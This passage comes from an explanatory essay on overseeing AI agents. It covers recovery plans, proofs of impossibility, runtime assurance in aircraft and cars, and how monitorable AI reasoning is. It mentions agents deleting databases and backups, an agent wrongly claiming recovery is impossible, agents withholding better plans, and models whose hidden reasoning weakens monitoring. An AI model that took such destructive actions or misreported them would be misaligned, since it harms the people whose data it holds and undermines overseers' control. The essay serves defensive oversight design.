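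ARIA has since cancelled an £18 million project to develop specialised AI and moved the money to general tools for modelling and proof. It also dropped a planned second round of applications in physical systems and made cybersecurity the main focus, according to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*. Existing projects on physical systems continue. One team interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains for its modelling work, which suggests how much effort such models take.

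ARIA now invites teams to build security-critical software with machine-checked proofs under clearly stated assumptions, and a separate team will attack each system. Ammann cites an earlier US programme in which verified software withstood sustained attacks on real systems, including a helicopter with people on board. That result supports formal models of software components, but not of everything around them.

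In *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple attributes ARIA's change of direction to faster AI progress than expected, and Ammann adds that early international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. ARIA does not present the change as a concession to the critics, but the programme's next demonstrations will be in software, where the critics' objection is weakest. Its longer-term aims still include energy grids, supply chains and clinical trials.

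Ammann's plans also include monitors that compare new observations with the model and flag anything that does not fit. These would catch some wrong models, for example if a database the model treats as lost reappeared. But a monitor cannot detect a safe option that nobody tries. If the overseer accepts the proof and never calls the hosting company, the copy expires after 24 hours and no observation contradicts the model.

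## Acting on a recovery plan, a proof of impossibility, or neither

An overseer may let the hosting company's copy expire by trusting a proof based on a wrong model or by waiting for a better proof. The overseer therefore needs a procedure that leads to a decision before the copy expires, whatever the solver has produced by then.

The overseer first suspends the agent's permission to delete or overwrite anything, confirms the current state with separate queries, and sets a time limit. If the copy expires at 18:00 and a restore takes 30 minutes, the overseer has to request the restore by 17:30, so the search should end somewhat earlier. Until then, one program looks for a recovery plan while another looks for a proof that none exists, and the checkers test any plan or proof they produce.

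| Outcome | What the overseer knows | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| A checked recovery plan | The plan works in the model | Carry it out one step at a time and confirm the state after each step |
| A checked proof that no recovery plan exists | Recovery is possible only if the model or the recorded state is wrong | Look for missing actions, confirm the assumptions, then accept the loss or approve an emergency measure |
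| Neither within the time limit | Recovery may or may not be possible | Keep the agent suspended, preserve anything that might help, try harmless steps and call in a person |

The overseer should not treat a missing proof as evidence that recovery is possible. In the 2017 planning experiment, 89 of the 212 tasks correctly found unsolvable with hmax ended without a checked certificate. A missing proof would be good evidence of that only if the overseer had tested the solver on similar models and found that it proves nearly every true claim in time. A missing plan is equally poor evidence that recovery is impossible.

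Self-driving cars also need a rule for when no path passes the check. The driving system in *AutoAgent0* (2026) brakes conservatively if it finds no acceptable path, though this braking is not assured to be safe as a checked path is. In *Safety-Oriented Dynamic Path Planning for Automated Vehicles* (2025), a planner that runs out of time can use the latest safe path from the unfinished computation, a safe part of the previous solution, or a separate path that stops the car. An AI agent can usually stop too, but stopping does not keep the hosting company's copy from expiring.

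### Ask for a recovery plan before the action

The overseer can avoid many of these emergencies by asking for evidence before a risky action. The overseer could allow the action unless somebody proves that the action would make recovery impossible, or block it unless the agent supplies a recovery plan for the state that would follow. The second rule usually takes less work and is safer.

Suppose the agent is in the state {db, backup, key} and proposes drop_db. The next state would be {backup, key}, and the agent supplies the plan "restore", which the checker confirms in one step. If the agent then proposes drop_backup, the next state would be {key}. The agent has no plan for that state, so the overseer blocks the action without needing a proof that {key} is unrecoverable.

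The two rules also have different effects when a solver fails. If the overseer blocks an action only when a checked proof shows that recovery would be impossible, every timeout lets an action through. If each of those 212 unsolvable tasks had resulted from a proposed action, the overseer would have allowed 42% of the actions. If the overseer requires a recovery plan, a timeout blocks the action, which may delay useful work but doesn't destroy anything.

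A plan can still fail if the model includes an action that doesn't work in reality. The overseer can reduce this risk by rehearsing the plan, for example by restoring the backup to a spare server before the agent deletes anything. If the proposed action has several possible outcomes, the agent needs a plan for each.

This rule protects the agent at every step because the agent starts in a state with a checked plan, and each permitted action leads to another state with a checked plan. If the agent can't find a plan for its next action, it stays where it is and still has its current plan.

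### How aircraft and robots keep a fallback

Engineers call this approach runtime assurance. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes how it saved an F-16 student pilot in May 2016. The pilot passed out in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity, and the aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. An automatic system then rolled the wings level, pulled up and recovered the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

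That system uses the Simplex architecture, in which a main controller that has not been fully verified does the normal work, and a monitor switches to a backup controller when necessary to avoid danger. The main controller can be a person, as in the F-16, or an AI system. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) proposes Simplex for systems with learned components that are too complex to verify completely. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) points out that copies of a controller can share the same design faults, so a second copy of the main controller would be a poor backup.

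Hobbs and colleagues explain the monitor's task with a vehicle moving towards a wall. If it can brake at 1 m/s², it can stop in time exactly when

v² ≤ 2d,

where v is its speed in metres per second and d its distance from the wall in metres. At 8 metres, the highest safe speed is 4 m/s. A vehicle travelling at 5 m/s needs 12.5 metres, so it has not yet hit the wall but can no longer avoid it.

For complex systems, engineers often cannot compute such a boundary. It is usually feasible, however, to simulate one recovery manoeuvre from one state. Before each action, the monitor can therefore:

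1. compute the state that the action would lead to;
2. simulate the backup manoeuvre from there;
3. allow the action if every simulated state is safe and the last one belongs to a set in which the system can stay safe indefinitely;
4. otherwise switch to the backup manoeuvre.

The final set might consist of states in which a car is parked or an aircraft is circling at a safe height. If the manoeuvre didn't have to end in this set, it might only postpone a crash until after the simulation ends.

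The backup controller does not have to be trustworthy either. In *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021) prove that checks during operation can replace advance verification of the backup controller. The backup controller proposes a fallback, and the monitor checks it. If the proposal fails the check, the system follows the last fallback that passed. In one of their case studies, neural networks steered groups of simulated F-16s without collisions, even though the networks sometimes gave unsafe commands. An overseer can likewise let the agent propose its own recovery plans, as long as an independent program checks them.

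Fail-safe motion planning applies the same principle to cars. In *Tackling Occlusions & Limited Sensor Range with Set-based Safety Verification* (2018), the car starts with a checked fail-safe path and follows a new path only if another fail-safe path will be available at the next step. *Hope for the Best, Prepare for the Worst* (2026) requires the fallback to avoid every position other road users could reach. In practice, the method assumes they obey traffic rules, so the guarantee may not hold if another driver breaks the rules.

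These precedents support the rule, but it may be less reliable for AI agents. *Contingency Planning for Safety-Critical Autonomous Vehicles* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that engineers typically use formal guarantees for physical hazards but rely heavily on tests for unfamiliar situations and errors of meaning. An AI agent that misunderstands an instruction makes an error of meaning. A software agent may also need a different recovery plan for each system it uses, whereas an aircraft's pull-up manoeuvre works in many situations.

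False alarms are another problem. One pilot told researchers that a single unnecessary pull-up would probably make pilots turn the F-16 system off. Its designers therefore ranked "do no harm" and "do not interfere" above preventing collisions, and counted a pull-up as acceptable if it began less than 1.5 seconds before the last possible moment. An overseer who demands a recovery plan every time the agent opens a file can expect users to react the same way. It makes more sense to require plans only for actions that delete, overwrite, send or pay for something.

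### Actions that nobody can undo

Some useful actions are irreversible by design. An agent may have to erase a customer's records at the customer's request, email a contract or revoke a leaked password. If the overseer required a way back to the exact earlier state, the agent could do none of these.

The overseer can instead require that whatever must survive remains recoverable. Hobbs and colleagues ask only that an action leave a safe action available later. An aircraft, for example, can burn fuel it cannot get back as long as it keeps enough to reach a runway. For the customer's request, the recovery goal could be "the database contains all other customers' records and none of this customer's". If the agent deletes the wrong table, it can restore the backup, then erase the right records. The overseer can delete the backup after confirming that the erasure worked.

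For other actions, no suitable recovery goal exists. An agent that emails a confidential file to the wrong address cannot make the recipient forget it. The overseer should ask a person to approve the specific message before it is sent, or delay it long enough for someone to cancel it. The rule also doesn't help if every option, including waiting, causes a permanent loss. The overseer then has to decide which loss is worse, and neither a plan nor a proof can determine that.

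### When a proof of impossibility is worth its cost

A proof of impossibility can help the overseer reject a plan before it runs. An agent that lacks a recovery plan may keep proposing variations of the same idea, but once a proof shows that all of them fail, the overseer need not consider any more of them. The overseer can also reuse a checked inductive set, since testing another state against it may take only microseconds.

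A proof can also justify an expensive or harmful emergency measure. The action restore_server overwrites other customers' data, so the overseer should want strong evidence that no harmless plan exists before allowing it. But if waiting for a proof would do more harm than the measure, the overseer should not require one.

Proofs are useful for testing an agent's claim that a task is impossible. If Replit's agent had been required to attach a proof, and the overseer's model had included the rollback, no proof would have passed the check, and a planner could have returned the rollback as a plan. An honest agent may fail to prove a true claim, so without a proof the overseer should treat the claim as undecided and not assume that the agent lied.

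After an incident, investigators usually have more time, and they can use plans and proofs to find the action that made recovery impossible. They need a recovery plan from the state before that action and a proof of impossibility for the state after it. Suppose the agent ran drop_db and then drop_backup. After drop_db, the state was {backup, key}, and the agent could still have run restore. After drop_backup, only {key} was left, which is unrecoverable, so drop_backup was the action that made recovery impossible.

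Investigators can find the action that made recovery impossible without testing every state in a long log. If the log contains only modelled actions and no unsafe states, every state after an unrecoverable one is also unrecoverable. Otherwise, the agent could have recovered from the earlier state by taking the logged actions to the later one and then following its recovery plan. Investigators can therefore test the middle state, discard the half of the log that cannot contain the action, and repeat. For 1,000 actions, this takes about ten tests, provided that each test produces a plan or a proof.

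### What people need besides a valid proof

Someone who has to approve an emergency measure will also want to know why recovery is impossible. *Why Couldn't You do that?* (Sreedharan, Srivastava and colleagues, 2019) explains this as Sarwar and Ray do, by naming the first necessary step that the agent cannot take. In one example, a user asks for one taxi for four people and is told this is impossible. A helpful explanation is that the taxi would at some point have to hold three passengers, but a new city rule allows only two.

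To find such explanations, their program first looks for a simplified model with just enough detail to make the task unsolvable. It then removes a little more detail, so that plans exist again, and lists the subgoals that all those plans must achieve. Finally, it returns to the more detailed model and finds the first subgoal that the agent cannot achieve in the required order. The average time ranged from under a second to about six minutes across five standard types of planning task, so the program may be too slow in an emergency.

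Sreedharan and colleagues also asked people which explanations they preferred. Of 39 participants, 95% chose a short explanation over a list of three failed plans. In a second group of 60, about 75% chose an explanation that named the unreachable subgoal, and about 44% wanted both the subgoal and an example of a plan that fails. The researchers did not test whether the explanations led to better decisions.

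Another approach is to look for "excuses", which are changes to the starting state or the model that would make the task solvable. Sreedharan and colleagues object that excuses do not explain intuitively why a task is unsolvable. But excuses can be more useful to an overseer than an explanation because they suggest what to look for. For example, recovery from the state {key} would be possible if backup were true, so the overseer should ask whether anyone has another copy.

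A person who has to decide therefore needs a short summary with the proof. It should give:

- the claim in plain words;
- the first necessary step that the agent cannot take;
- the changes that would make recovery possible;
- the confirmed facts about the current state, with the time of each check;
- the people and systems whose actions the model includes;
- the assumptions and the deadline.

### Evidence that does not depend on the agent's reasoning

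Overseers often read the reasoning that an AI model writes down before it acts, but this is becoming less reliable. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2 December 2026) reports that several properties that make it possible to monitor AI systems are weakening. In the technical report behind this finding, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues add that some are weakening faster than they expected.

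One reason is that newer models can solve harder problems without writing out their reasoning. GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems this way that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, while the limit for earlier models was about six minutes, according to a Chinese news report on the findings (凤凰网, *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？*, 2026). Wang, Low and colleagues also expect written reasoning to become a less useful guide as models grow more capable (*What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, 2026).

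AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines monitorability as how well people can tell what a system is doing from its actions, outputs and other available evidence. Checked plans and proofs are evidence of this kind. The checker uses only the model, the current state and the plan or certificate, so the check works even if the agent's written reasoning is dishonest, incomplete or missing.

Plans and proofs cannot replace monitoring, because a valid recovery plan does not show that the agent will follow it or that the agent has no other aims. The agent could also supply a plan that uses more resources than necessary and withhold a better one. An overseer who suspects this can ask for a lower-bound certificate, which proves that no other plan uses fewer resources.

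### From alarm to decision

Suppose an agent deletes a database and its only backup at 18:00 on Monday. The hosting company keeps some deleted databases for 24 hours and needs up to 30 minutes to restore one. The overseer's model includes this service, but the overseer doesn't know whether it covers this database. Nobody notices the loss until Tuesday afternoon.

| Time on Tuesday | What happens |
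|---|---|
| 16:30 | An alarm reports that the database is missing. The agent says recovery is impossible. The overseer suspends its permission to delete or overwrite data. |
| 16:35 | The overseer's own queries find a key but no database or backup. The state is {key} or {key, retained}. The overseer sets a time limit of 17:15, which leaves 30 minutes for the restore and 15 to spare. |
| 16:36 | The agent submits the certificate ¬db ∧ ¬backup. The checker rejects it because provider_restore leads out of the set. |
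| 16:37 | A planner finds that provider_restore works from {key, retained}. A solver proves that {key} is unrecoverable. |
| 16:40 | The overseer asks the company to restore the database and to keep any copy beyond 18:00. |
| 16:55 | The company confirms that it has a copy and starts the restore. |
| 17:20 | The database is back, and the overseer confirms that the expected records are there. |

At 16:37, the overseer had neither a plan nor a proof that covered both possible states. But there was no reason to keep searching until 17:15, because requesting a restore does no harm if the company has no copy.

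If the company had replied that it had no copy, the state would have been {key}, and the proof from 16:37 would have applied. The overseer would then have asked colleagues for old exports before approving the expensive work of rebuilding the database from emails and invoices. If the company had not replied by 17:15, 35 minutes after the restore request, the overseer should have phoned for an answer.

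On Wednesday, the overseer adds a rule that the agent may delete a database or backup only with a checked recovery plan that does not rely on the hosting company.
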